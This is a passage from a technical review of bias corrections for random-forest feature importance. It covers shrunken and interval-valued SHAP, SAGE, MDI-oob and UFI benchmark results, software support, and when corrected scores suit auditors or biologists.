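$$\beta=\frac{0.1\cdot 0.09}{0.1\cdot 0.09+0.9\cdot 0.01}=0.5 .$$

The real effects shrink from 0.3 to 0.15, and the spurious ones from 0.1 to 0.05. The global score is better, but the explanations for the 10% are now half as large as they should be.

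Loecher suggests averaging the slopes from both halves of the data, or using more than two parts, as in cross-validation. The correlation between in-sample and out-of-sample SHAP values can also be used to test individual features for overfitting. Overall accuracy may not reveal such overfitting, because models of quite different complexity often predict almost equally well. An overly complex model may lose little accuracy but give very misleading explanations.

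Liang and Rewolinski's Local MDI+ offers another way to shrink local explanations, using the same kind of penalised regression as MDI+. To score a feature for a case, it multiplies the value in each of the feature's columns by that column's coefficient and adds the results. Coefficients that rest on a few cases shrink the most, so the method can treat a feature's reliable and unreliable splits differently. On twelve real data sets, models using only the features it selected predicted about 10% better on average than models using features selected by other local methods. But like MDI+, it describes the regression rather than the original forest.

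### Does rescaling restore local accuracy?

After shrinking, the values for a case no longer add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. To restore this property, Loecher multiplies all the shrunken values of a case by

$$\gamma=\frac{\sum_k\phi_k}{\sum_k\beta_k\phi_k}.$$

The rescaled values do have the right sum, but the formula can badly distort them when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Take a case with two features, one with a slope of 0.5 and one with a slope of 1:

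| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value φ | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Slope β | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Shrunken value βφ | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Rescaled value γβφ, with γ = −2 | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Shrinking changes the sum from positive to negative, so γ is negative and rescaling reverses the sign of both features' values. Feature 2 has a slope of 1, so the out-of-sample values fully support its effect of −0.20, but the rescaled explanation gives it +0.40. If feature 1 had a slope of two thirds, the shrunken values would add up to zero and γ would be undefined.

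Loecher writes that the rescaled values also keep the other two properties of SHAP values, consistency and missingness. Missingness does hold whenever γ is defined, because a value of zero stays zero, but consistency can fail. Suppose feature 1's SHAP value is +0.50, feature 2's is −0.20, and the slopes are the same as before. Then γ is 6 and feature 1's rescaled value is 1.5. If the model changes so that feature 1 contributes a further 0.10 and nothing else changes, γ falls to 4 and feature 1's rescaled value falls to 1.2, which violates consistency because the feature's contribution has grown. Neither 1.5 nor 1.2 can be a change in a probability, since a probability can't change by more than 1.

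Rescaling can undo the correction even when γ is well behaved. If every feature has a slope of 0.1, γ is 10 and rescaling restores the original SHAP values. This happens because local accuracy requires the SHAP values to account for the whole overfitted prediction, including the memorised part.

An analyst could instead keep the shrunken values and report the missing amount separately. In the table's example, the features would have values of +0.15 and −0.20, and the remaining +0.15 would be reported as the part of the prediction that the out-of-sample comparison does not support. Global rankings, which were Loecher's main goal, need no rescaling.

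### Interval-valued SHAP

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, from October 2026, uses no out-of-sample responses. It asks how much a SHAP value could change if the tree had received a few more training cases with unknown responses. If a leaf has N cases, n of them positive, and m of these virtual cases land in it, its mean could lie anywhere in the interval

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\;\frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

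The lower end is the value if all the virtual cases are negative, and the upper end is the value if they are all positive. The first two leaves in this table come from the paper's worked example, and the third is the left leaf of the example split on noise.

| Positive cases | Virtual cases | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 60 | 1 | 20/61 = 0.328 | 21/61 = 0.344 |
| 30 of 50 | 2 | 30/52 = 0.577 | 32/52 = 0.615 |
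| 3 of 4 | 2 | 3/6 = 0.500 | 5/6 = 0.833 |

The analyst chooses only the total number of virtual cases, s, usually 1 or 2. The splits stay fixed, so each SHAP value is still a weighted sum of leaf means. To find the lowest possible SHAP value, the algorithm places the virtual cases one at a time, each in the leaf where it lowers the value most. This gives the exact bound for a single tree, because each further case in the same leaf has a smaller effect than the last. The algorithm finds the upper bound the same way. A milder version averages over random placements instead of using the worst one, which makes the intervals narrower.

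In the example split, a case that goes left has a SHAP value of 0.25. With s = 2, the value is lowest if both virtual cases land in the left leaf and are negative, which makes the left mean 0.50 and the SHAP value 0.10. It is highest, at 0.31, if one positive virtual case lands on the left and one negative lands on the right. The interval is therefore [0.10, 0.31].

For a global score, the paper takes the smallest absolute value in each case's interval and averages over the cases. A case whose interval includes zero contributes nothing. In the example, the cases on the left contribute 0.10 each instead of 0.25, and those on the right 0.067 instead of 0.167. The noise feature's importance over the ten in-bag cases therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.08. If both leaves had a hundred times as many cases with the same shares of positives, the importance would fall only to 0.198. The score thus penalises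 features whose importance comes from small leaves, as it often does for noise features with many distinct values.

The intervals are also useful for individual explanations. In a data set on diabetes, a single tree predicted that one patient did not have the disease. Blood glucose had an absolute SHAP value of 0.137, with an interval from 0.133 to 0.141, and body mass index had 0.130, with an interval from 0.122 to 0.135. These intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are well above the interval for age, which runs from 0.053 to 0.073. Overlap is a cautious criterion because the extremes for two features may require the virtual cases to be in different places. A sharper test would compute an interval for the difference between the two SHAP values.

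To check whether the intervals reflect real instability, the paper retrained its models on 100 bootstrap samples of four data sets. For each case, it compared the width of every feature's interval with how much that feature's SHAP value varied across the retrained models. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests and between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees. Part of this agreement may be due to size, since features with large SHAP values can have both wider intervals and more variation across models. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the intervals are wide enough.

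For forests, the bounds are approximate. The algorithm places each virtual case in the worst leaf of every tree, even if no real case could land in all of those leaves at once. This can make the intervals wider than necessary.

In the five-feature experiment, the score reduced the importance of noise features with many categories. The paper warns that the score measures stability and is not an out-of-sample validation score. The virtual cases have no responses, so they can't be used to check whether a pattern the tree found is due to chance. The score barely reduces the importance of a chance split between two large leaves, but it removes much of the importance of a real effect in a small group of cases. In the paper's ranking test with 50 features, the AUC rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. The paper also defines a score that uses the largest absolute value in each interval, for analysts who would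 rather keep a noise feature than lose a real one.

### SAGE and the loss

A different approach is to divide up the model's accuracy instead of its predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call their version Shapley additive global importance (SAGE). The value of a set of features S is the reduction in expected loss from knowing those features:

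$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\bar f,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X),Y)\big],$$

where ℓ is the loss, f̄ is the average prediction and f_S is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. SAGE values are the Shapley values of v. They add up to the model's total reduction in loss, and a feature that makes the predictions worse can have a negative score.

For squared error, expanding the square shows how SAGE is related to response weighting:

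$$\mathrm{SAGE}_k=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_k(X)\,(Y-\bar f)\big]-V_k ,$$

where V_k is feature k's Shapley share of the variance of the predictions. The expectation is the response-weighted SHAP score, except that it subtracts the average prediction instead of the average response. On new cases it is zero for a noise feature that is independent of the other features, which leaves −V_k, the accuracy lost because the trees split on that feature.

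In the example split, SAGE is +0.042 when computed on the in-bag cases, the same as the impurity reduction. On new cases with half positives on each side, it is −0.042. This is the squared-error score that Zhou and Hooker rejected because it over-corrects MDI. SAGE therefore needs held-out or OOB cases, and even then its scores for noise features aren't centred on zero. Averaging over a forest's trees reduces the variance of the predictions, so noise features usually lose much less than they would in a single tree. A noise feature whose SHAP values have a standard deviation of 0.063 would lose about 0.004, compared with X2's score of 0.04 in the example with 30% and 70% positives.

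If the model predicts as well as possible and the loss is cross-entropy, SAGE measures how much information each feature adds about the response. Its formula is then the same as the one Sutera and colleagues connect with MDI in totally randomized trees and infinite data. A fitted forest does not predict as well as possible, so noise features may still get nonzero scores in practice.

Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE by adding features in random orders and measuring the change in loss. They draw values for the features not yet added independently of those already added, which can create unrealistic combinations when features are correlated. The method needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than averaging separate SHAP explanations of the loss. Even so, Loecher found the code extremely slow and ran only limited tests with it.

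### SHAP values of the true relationship

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) estimates global SHAP importance for the true expected response given the features, rather than for the fitted model. A feature that has no influence on the expected response then has a true score of zero, even if a particular forest splits on it.

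The usual approach fits a model and averages the absolute SHAP values, so the model's errors carry over into the score. This bias is negligible only if the errors shrink faster than 1/√n as the sample grows, which is generally impossible. The proposed estimator therefore adds two corrections, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the model's predictions. The second multiplies the difference between response and prediction by an estimated weight, using cases that were not used to fit the model. With both corrections, the errors can shrink more slowly than 1/√n and the confidence intervals will still be valid in large samples.

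The absolute value causes another difficulty because it has a sharp corner at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that gets closer to the absolute value as the sample grows, which is unnecessary for squared SHAP values because the square function is already smooth.

The guarantees hold for large samples. In small ones, the correction may barely reduce the error for noise features. In the example split, the average squared SHAP value is 0.042. If four new cases fall on one side of the split and six on the other, with half of each group positive, the corrected estimate is 0.042 − 0.083 = −0.042. The error is as large as before but has the opposite sign. Both estimates approach zero as the model improves.

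For irrelevant features, the estimated variance goes to zero in large samples, so the usual normal approximation for confidence intervals fails. Whitehouse and colleagues set a minimum for the variance, which keeps the intervals valid but can make them wider than necessary for features with weak effects.

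## Which corrections best separate real features from noise?

Most researchers who proposed a correction tested it on their own simulations, so their results are hard to compare. An exception is a simulation that Li and colleagues designed in 2019 to test MDI-oob. Loecher used it again in 2020 and 2023, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* used it in 2026. Some results from this simulation conflict, partly because the settings differ. Its design also favours certain kinds of correction.

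### The 50-feature benchmark

Each data set has 50 independent features. The j-th feature takes the values 0, 1, …, j, so the first is a yes/no feature and the last has 51 distinct values. The simulation picks five informative features at random from the first ten, and the other 45 features are noise. If S is the set of informative features, the chance of a positive response is

$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},\qquad \eta=\frac{2}{5}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{X_j}{j}-1 .$$

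Dividing by j puts all features on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of a positive response is 27% when all five informative features are at their lowest values and 73% when all are at their highest.

Each informative feature has a weak effect. An informative yes/no feature raises the chance of a positive response from about 45% to 55%, which explains 1% of the variance in the response. If all values of a feature are equally likely, an informative feature with 11 values explains 0.4%, and the five informative features together explain about 2.5%. In the version with a numeric response, the noise has 100 times the variance of the signal, so the five together explain 1%.

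This design is close to a worst case for MDI because 40 of the 45 noise features have more distinct values than any informative feature. A score that ignored the responses and ranked the features with the most distinct values first would place each informative feature below those 40 and, on average, above half of the five noise features among the first ten. Its AUC would be 2.5/45 = 0.056. An AUC far below 0.5 means that a score systematically ranks noise features above informative ones, and MDI's AUC of 0.10 to 0.12 is not much better than that of this ranking.

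Ranking the features with the fewest values first also ignores the responses, yet it would give an AUC of 0.944. The benchmark therefore penalises a bias towards high-cardinality features and rewards a bias against them. If the simulation drew the informative features from all 50, both rankings would have an AUC of 0.5.

Simple correlation is a fairer standard of comparison. By a rough calculation, ranking the features by their absolute correlation with the yes/no response would give an AUC of about 0.89 with 1,000 cases and 0.97 with 2,000. The benchmark suits this method because its effects are nearly linear, but the figures show that the data contain enough information to find most of the informative features.

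### Results for the impurity corrections

Li and colleagues used 1,000 cases and forests of 100 trees, with ten candidate features at each split. The table gives the average AUC over 40 repetitions for minimum leaf sizes of 1 and 100. "OOB impurity" is the impurity reduction recomputed on OOB cases.

| Score | Yes/no response, leaf size 1 | Numeric response, leaf size 1 | Yes/no response, leaf size 100 | Numeric response, leaf size 100 |
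|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| OOB impurity | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Global SHAP importance | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| AIR | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| UFI | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

MDI-oob and UFI were best at separating real features from noise when the response was yes/no. The two scores are nearly the same, so, as expected, their results differed too little to matter. Li and colleagues write that MDI-oob was best in every simulated setting, but UFI was slightly ahead for a numeric response with deep trees.

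AIR and permutation importance did much worse, although neither systematically favors noise features with many values, as MDI does. AIR probably did worse because its scores vary more for some features than for others, so with 40 high-cardinality noise features, some will score high by chance. Li and colleagues attribute permutation importance's poor results to the weak signal. Their forests predicted poorly on test data, so shuffling an informative feature reduced accuracy hardly more than shuffling a noise feature. The ranking improved when they made the signal stronger.

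With a numeric response and deep trees, no importance score had an AUC above 0.54, while ranking features by correlation would give about 0.73. The corrections raised the AUC from 0.09 to about 0.5, which is no better than a random order, because removing the bias can't help identify an effect that the forest has barely learned.

### Later results on the same benchmark

The later papers used only the yes/no response. Loecher's forests had three candidate features at each split. In the table, a dash means the paper did not test that score.

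| | Loecher, 2020 | Loecher, 2023 | *Interval-valued SHAP*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Repetitions | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Candidate features per split | 3 | 3 | not stated |
| Minimum leaf size | 1 | 1 | probably 5, 10 or 20 |
| MDI | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| OOB impurity | 0.28 | – | – |
| OOB impurity, with n′/(n′ − 1) | 0.66 | – | – |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |
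| AIR | 0.68 | – | – |
| Penalized Gini, α = 0.5, λ = 1 | 0.78 | – | – |
| The same, with n/(n − 1) | 0.92 | – | – |
| Global SHAP importance | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP, in-bag cases only | 0.56 | – | – |
| SHAP, OOB cases only | 0.73 | 0.73 | – |
| Shrunken SHAP, two forests | – | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Shrunken SHAP, one forest | – | – | 0.85 |
| Interval SHAP, smallest values | – | – | 0.83 |
| Interval SHAP, largest values | – | – | 0.81 |

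The penalized Gini score with α = 0.5 and λ = 1 is the same as UFI, so its AUC of 0.78 is close to the 0.72 that Li and colleagues found for UFI. AIR, permutation importance and SHAP all did better in Loecher's tests than in theirs. The number of candidate features may explain this. Trees split on an informative feature more often when it competes with only two other candidates than when it competes with nine, most of which have many values and fit noise well.

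### Is 0.92 the best result?

The score with the highest AUC in the table has a known bias. Loecher found that the n/(n − 1) correction makes the score's ranking depend on the number of categories.

The correction multiplies the in-bag and OOB impurities by n/(n − 1), with n being the number of cases of each kind in the node. The factor is largest in small nodes, so it raises the impurity of the children more than that of the parent. For a split on noise, this lowers the average impurity reduction from zero to roughly

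$$-\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n'_t}\right),$$

where n_t and n′_t are the numbers of in-bag and OOB cases in the node. MDI weights each split by its share of the cases, so after weighting every split costs a feature about the same amount. The features with the most splits lose the most, and those are usually the features with many values.

The bias against high-cardinality features is an advantage on this benchmark, since every informative feature has at most 11 values. Loecher attributes the AUC of 0.92 to a wider gap between informative features and noise, but part of that gap probably comes from this bias. An informative feature with 40 values would lose importance in the same way. The uncorrected version's AUC of 0.78 is therefore better evidence of how well an OOB correction can rank features.

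The result for OOB impurity is easier to interpret because the n′/(n′ − 1) factor raised the AUC from 0.28 to 0.66 by removing a bias instead of introducing one. But the corrected score still does not measure whether the OOB cases agree with the in-bag cases, which may be why UFI did better.

### Why the results for shrunken SHAP disagree

Shrinking raised the AUC of SHAP values from 0.66 to 0.89 in Loecher's test but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.79 in the 2026 paper. The two tests' AUCs differ more without shrinking than with it, so the main puzzle is why uncorrected SHAP values did so well in the later test.

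One reason is that Loecher computes ordinary SHAP values on the training cases, whereas *Interval-valued SHAP* defines its scores on test cases. Switching to OOB cases raised Loecher's AUC from 0.66 to 0.73. Larger leaves probably helped too. *Interval-valued SHAP* has a general protocol that chooses a minimum leaf size of 5, 10 or 20 by cross-validation, although its description of the 50-feature test doesn't repeat this. In tests by Li and colleagues, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 100 increased the AUC of SHAP values from 0.55 to 0.68.

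When there is less bias to remove, it matters more that splitting the data between two forests leaves each with fewer cases. The correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.89 when the number of cases drops from 2,000 to 1,000, which suggests how large the effect can be.

The 2026 paper also reports an AUC of 0.85 for a score it calls SHAP-oob. From its description, this appears to be Loecher's single-forest version of shrinking, which compares in-bag and OOB SHAP values, rather than the OOB-only score for which Loecher reports 0.73. If so, the version of shrinking that uses all the data had the highest AUC in the test, and only the version that divides the data failed to help.

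However, five repetitions are too few to establish any of these differences. Each data set has only five informative features, so the AUC of a single repetition has a standard deviation of roughly 0.12. The standard error is then about 0.05 for an average over five repetitions and 0.012 for an average over 100. Comparing the scores on the same data sets makes the differences somewhat more reliable, but a range of 0.79 to 0.85 could still easily be due to chance. Loecher's improvement from 0.66 to 0.89 is far too large to be due to chance.

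Loecher's comparison also has a problem. The 2020 paper reports 1,000 cases and the 2023 paper 2,000, yet the AUCs for MDI, permutation importance, SHAP and OOB SHAP are identical to two decimals. Doubling the number of cases should have changed at least some of them. Either the 2023 paper repeats the 2020 results or one of the papers gives the wrong sample size. If the results were repeated, shrunken SHAP had twice as much data as the scores it outperformed. The extra data might have raised its AUC by about 0.1, less than half of the improvement.

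The evidence supports shrinking SHAP values when they are computed on the training data of a forest with single-case leaves. It doesn't show whether shrinking helps or harms when the forest has larger leaves and the SHAP values are computed on test cases.

### A test on genomic data

Li and colleagues ran a second test with real features. These were ChIP-chip and ChIP-seq laboratory measurements of how strongly 80 biomolecules, such as DNA-binding proteins, are enriched at 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, chose five at random as informative, and shuffled the values of the others to break any link with those five. They then simulated responses with almost the same formulas as before and kept the same forest settings.

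| Score | Yes/no response, leaf size 1 | Numeric response, leaf size 1 | Yes/no response, leaf size 100 | Numeric response, leaf size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| OOB impurity | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Permutation importance | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Global SHAP importance | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIR | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
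| UFI | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| MDI-oob | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The scores are much closer together than in the simulation. Any of the 80 features could be informative, so the noise features do not tend to have more distinct values than the informative ones, and a method gains nothing from a bias against features with many distinct values. There are also almost four times as many cases. With a numeric response and deep trees, MDI still tied with OOB impurity for the worst score, so its problems are not limited to designs chosen to expose them.

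The numeric response was the easier task here, whereas the yes/no response was easier in the simulation. Feature scaling may explain this. In the numeric version, the amount of noise is proportional to the variance of the signal, so scaling the features makes no difference. In the yes/no version, the effect depends on how much the scaled features vary. If a few extreme measurements set a feature's range, most of its scaled values lie close together and barely affect the response.

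This would also help explain why permutation importance had an AUC of 0.97 for the numeric response and 0.54 for the yes/no response. An analyst who tested it only on the numeric response would judge the method very differently from one who tested it only on the yes/no response.

### What larger leaves add

In Li and colleagues' simulation with a yes/no response, larger leaves mainly improved the AUC of the scores that are still biased, MDI and SHAP values. The AUC hardly changed for MDI-oob (0.76 and 0.75) or AIR (0.56 and 0.55), so the results are more mixed than the paper's statement that larger leaves consistently improved the AUC of every method. Even with larger leaves, MDI had a lower AUC than MDI-oob with deep trees.

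In the genomic data, larger leaves helped the corrected scores as well. The AUC of MDI-oob for a yes/no response rose from 0.87 to 0.94. For a numeric response, every score, including plain MDI, reached at least 0.97. An analyst with enough cases and features of similar cardinality may therefore need no correction beyond larger leaves.

### Computing cost

Running times are hard to compare across papers. As Li and colleagues point out, some packages compute importance while they grow the trees, and the languages differ in speed. The amount of extra work is easier to compare:

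| Correction | Work in addition to an ordinary forest |
|---|---|
| AIR | little, but predictions need a separate forest |
| MDI-oob, UFI | about one round of predictions for the OOB cases |
| Jittering | more thresholds to search (1.6 times the running time in one test) |
| Permutation importance | a round of predictions for every feature |
| Conditional inference forest | significance tests at every node (300 times the running time in one test) |
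| SHAP on OOB cases | TreeSHAP for each tree separately |
| Shrunken SHAP, two forests | a second forest, and TreeSHAP on both |
| Interval SHAP | TreeSHAP, plus a search for both ends of each interval |

MDI-oob and UFI had the best results of the impurity scores that Li and colleagues tested, and they are also among the fastest to compute. The SHAP corrections take longer because TreeSHAP is slow on the deep trees that result from growing leaves down to a single case. Interval SHAP requires no retraining, but for every feature of every case, its search takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of virtual cases.

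### Software

R users have the most options. The ranger package includes AIR, and the tree.interpreter package computes MDI-oob for ranger forests if ranger records which cases each tree used (R-universe, *Random Forest Prediction Decomposition and Feature Importance Measure*). Loecher's *rfVarImpOOB* (2022) provides a package with three ways of combining in-bag and OOB Gini impurity. Some combinations in the penalized family give noise features a nonzero average score, so an analyst should check for this before choosing one.

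Code is publicly available for the methods from Li and colleagues, Loecher and the 2026 interval paper, but research code is usually less well tested and maintained than an established package.

scikit-learn, Python's main machine learning library, still has no corrected impurity score. *Ensembles*, a chapter of its user guide, warns that MDI is based on training data and favours features with many distinct values, and recommends permutation importance as an alternative without these flaws. The library's worked example on forest importances repeats the warning about high cardinality. The advice is sound on bias, but permutation importance had AUCs of only 0.49 and 0.65 on the 50-feature benchmark, so it can miss weak effects.

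scikit-learn's June release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026), list no new correction. The release did extend two feature-selection tools that accept a user-written importance function, so analysts can use them with MDI-oob or another corrected score. Treeple, a Python package for forests that can split on combinations of features, calculates MDI in essentially the same way as scikit-learn, according to its documentation, which gives the same warning.

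The next release of scikit-learn could make the bias worse for some users. According to the November 2026 development notes in *Version 1.10* (2026), random forests will be able to split directly on categorical features with up to 255 categories, for yes/no and single numeric responses. Until now, users have had to convert categories to numbers first. If the new trees can group categories freely, a feature with many categories will have far more possible splits than it does with integer codes. The option will be off by default until version 1.13, when forests will automatically use it for columns marked as categorical. The notes' entries on ensembles and model inspection add no corrected importance score.

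## What can a corrected score still get wrong, and when is no correction wanted?

A noise feature changes a forest's predictions if the forest splits on it, so whether its importance score is an error depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Loecher concedes that the preference for features with many categories is "a true effect" for someone studying the forest, because the trees split on such features more often and closer to the root. It is a bias only when the goal is to learn about the data. Unless the model matches the real relationship perfectly, no single score can describe both the forest and the data correctly.

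Researchers often confuse explaining a model with explaining the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, another method for explaining single predictions. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model.

Such conclusions can be wrong even without any cardinality bias. When Ragodos and his co-authors simulated linear relationships with independent features, the SHAP values often disagreed with the true effects, even in sign. One reason is that the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is

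$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where β is the feature's coefficient and μ its mean. A feature that raises the response therefore has a negative SHAP value in every case where it is below average. Dividing by x − μ brought the SHAP values closer to the true effects but did not remove the mismatch. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### An auditor examining a deployed model

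Suppose a bank uses a random forest to predict whether loan applicants will default, and one of the inputs is the application number. The number carries no information about default, but the trees split on it because every applicant has a different one. Two applicants who differ only in application number can therefore get different predictions, and the bank may refuse one of them a loan as a result. MDI-oob gives the number a score near zero, and shrunken SHAP reduces its contribution. An auditor who saw only these scores would wrongly conclude that the number plays no part in the bank's decisions.

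The auditor therefore needs uncorrected SHAP values computed on new applicants, since those are the people the bank uses the model to judge. A corrected score still helps the auditor decide whether the bank has a good reason to use the feature. If the application number has a high uncorrected importance and a corrected score near zero, the model has probably memorised noise.

When features are correlated, the auditor also has to choose between interventional SHAP values, which break the link between known and unknown features, and observational ones, which keep it. With observational values, knowing one feature therefore changes what the model is expected to predict from the others. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that interventional values are true to the model and observational values are true to the data.

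Suppose a model outputs X1 and ignores a second feature, X2. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained. The interventional SHAP values are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. The observational values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. If X2 comes first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and X1 then adds 0.2. If X1 comes first, it adds 1 and X2 adds nothing. The averages are 0.6 for X1 and 0.4 for X2.

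For the bank, Chen and colleagues prefer interventional values, since changing a feature that the model ignores cannot help an applicant. They tested this with a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. But the test strongly favours that ranking, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its interventional SHAP value.

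Observational values could also show an auditor that a model depends indirectly on a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received a nonzero observational value because it is correlated with features that were. Neither version of TreeSHAP can reveal this kind of dependence, because both give zero to a feature that no tree splits on.

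*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between the two kinds of SHAP value "a source of controversy" and compares them on four prediction tasks with US census data.

### A biologist screening genes

A biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug needs a corrected score. The biologist has little interest in the model itself, since another model might predict equally well from different genes. If a gene unrelated to the response ranks high, the laboratory wastes an experiment on it, even though the forest did use that gene.

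A correction that removes the credit for noise still leaves open how to divide credit among genes that are active together. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the lasso drops a gene that affects the response and keeps a correlated one instead, the dropped gene gets an interventional SHAP value of zero. Observational SHAP values share the credit among the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 at every point in the list than ranking by interventional values.

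Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, worked about as well. The elastic net also recovered more genes than the lasso when both were explained with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the observational values took six hours.

When a score shares credit among correlated genes, a gene that only accompanies the real cause can also rank high. This may be acceptable in a screen, where later experiments test the candidates, but less so if the ranking is the final result.

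### What impurity importance estimates with unlimited data

A corrected score that averages zero for noise features may still rank the informative ones incorrectly. Scornet studied what MDI would measure without chance splits, using ideal trees that choose each split from the true distribution of the data. Problems that remain in these trees don't come from overfitting, so OOB cases can't correct them.

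As described earlier, MDI divides up the explained variance if the features are independent and their effects simply add up:

$$Y=\sum_j m_j(X_j)+\varepsilon .$$

As an ideal tree grows deeper, the MDI of each feature tends to the variance of m_j(X_j), and this limit is the same for all ideal trees. The MDI of a real tree approaches the same value if its depth is large but fixed and the sample keeps growing. For a linear effect with coefficient α and a feature uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the value is α²/12.

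Even in this simple setting, MDI and SHAP values can rank features differently without either being wrong, because MDI measures variance and global SHAP importance measures average absolute change. Suppose one yes/no feature shifts the response by +0.2 or −0.2, equally often, and a second adds 1 in 5% of cases and nothing in the rest. The first explains a variance of 0.04 and the second 0.0475, so MDI ranks the second higher. Their average absolute effects are 0.2 and 0.095, so SHAP ranks the first higher.

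Scornet warns against computing MDI from fully grown trees, but very shallow trees can also distort the ranking. In the earlier model Y = X + Z + ε, one split on the yes/no Z captures all of its variance, which is 1. The continuous X also has a variance of 1, but one level of splits captures only 0.64 of it and two levels capture 0.88. A shallow forest therefore ranks Z above X. An OOB correction leaves this order unchanged because the missing part of X's score is not due to chance.

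### When effects interact

If the effect of one feature depends on another, equally good trees can give different scores. Scornet's example with two features is, apart from a constant factor,

$$Y=4\,X_1X_2+\varepsilon ,$$

where both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They play identical roles, so a fair score would be the same for both.

Splitting on X1 at 0.5 produces two halves with mean responses of 0.5 and 1.5, which reduces the impurity by 0.25. The tree can then split both halves on X2, giving means of 0.25 and 0.75 in the half with small X1, and 0.75 and 2.25 in the other half. These two splits together reduce the impurity by another 0.3125. If the tree splits on X2 first, X2 gets 0.25 and X1 gets 0.3125.

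Both trees have now divided the data into the same four regions and can continue in the same way. Their final scores for X1 therefore differ by 0.0625, about 8% of the variance that the features explain. The feature used first gets the lower score, so how often a feature appears near the root would also be a poor guide to its importance.

Averaging over many randomised trees evens out the scores in this example because the features are interchangeable. When features are not interchangeable, there is no obvious right way to divide a joint effect between them. Scornet considers variable importance "intrinsically ill-defined" for such models.

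### Near-duplicate features

Correlation can make the scores from single trees differ far more. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + ε, and X1 and X2 are always either both below 0.5 or both above it, but are otherwise random. Their correlation is 0.75. An ideal tree can split on either feature first, and that split reduces impurity by 0.25. After that, the features are independent within each half, and each explains only another 0.021. One tree therefore gives X1 a score of 0.271 and X2 0.021, and an equally good tree gives the reverse. Scornet proved that only the sum of the two scores is determined.

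That sum is 0.292, compared with 0.167 if the features were independent. Positive correlation therefore raises the pair's total importance. It also makes early splits on the pair more likely. The tree would split first on a third, independent feature only if that feature's coefficient were at least twice as large.

A feature with no effect of its own can outrank the features that produce the response. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated Y = X1 + X2 + ε with three other features that do not appear in the formula. The correlation was 0.5 between X1 and X2 and 0.8 between every other pair. With 1,000 cases, the three extra features had the highest MDI.

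If all features and the noise have a variance of 1, X1 has a correlation of 0.75 with the response, and each extra feature has a correlation of 0.80. An extra feature is the better single predictor because it carries some information about both X1 and X2. Under the definition used for the corrections, a noise feature must be independent of the response, so the extra features are not noise. MDI-oob and UFI would therefore be right to give them positive scores, but those scores would mislead a biologist looking for causes.

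Fröhlich and colleagues change how the trees choose their splits. At each node, their method reweights the cases for each candidate feature so that the feature is roughly uncorrelated with the others. Researchers use similar weights to estimate treatment effects when patients were not assigned at random. A minimum effective sample size stops a few cases from dominating. Lowering this minimum removes more of the correlation but makes predictions less accurate.

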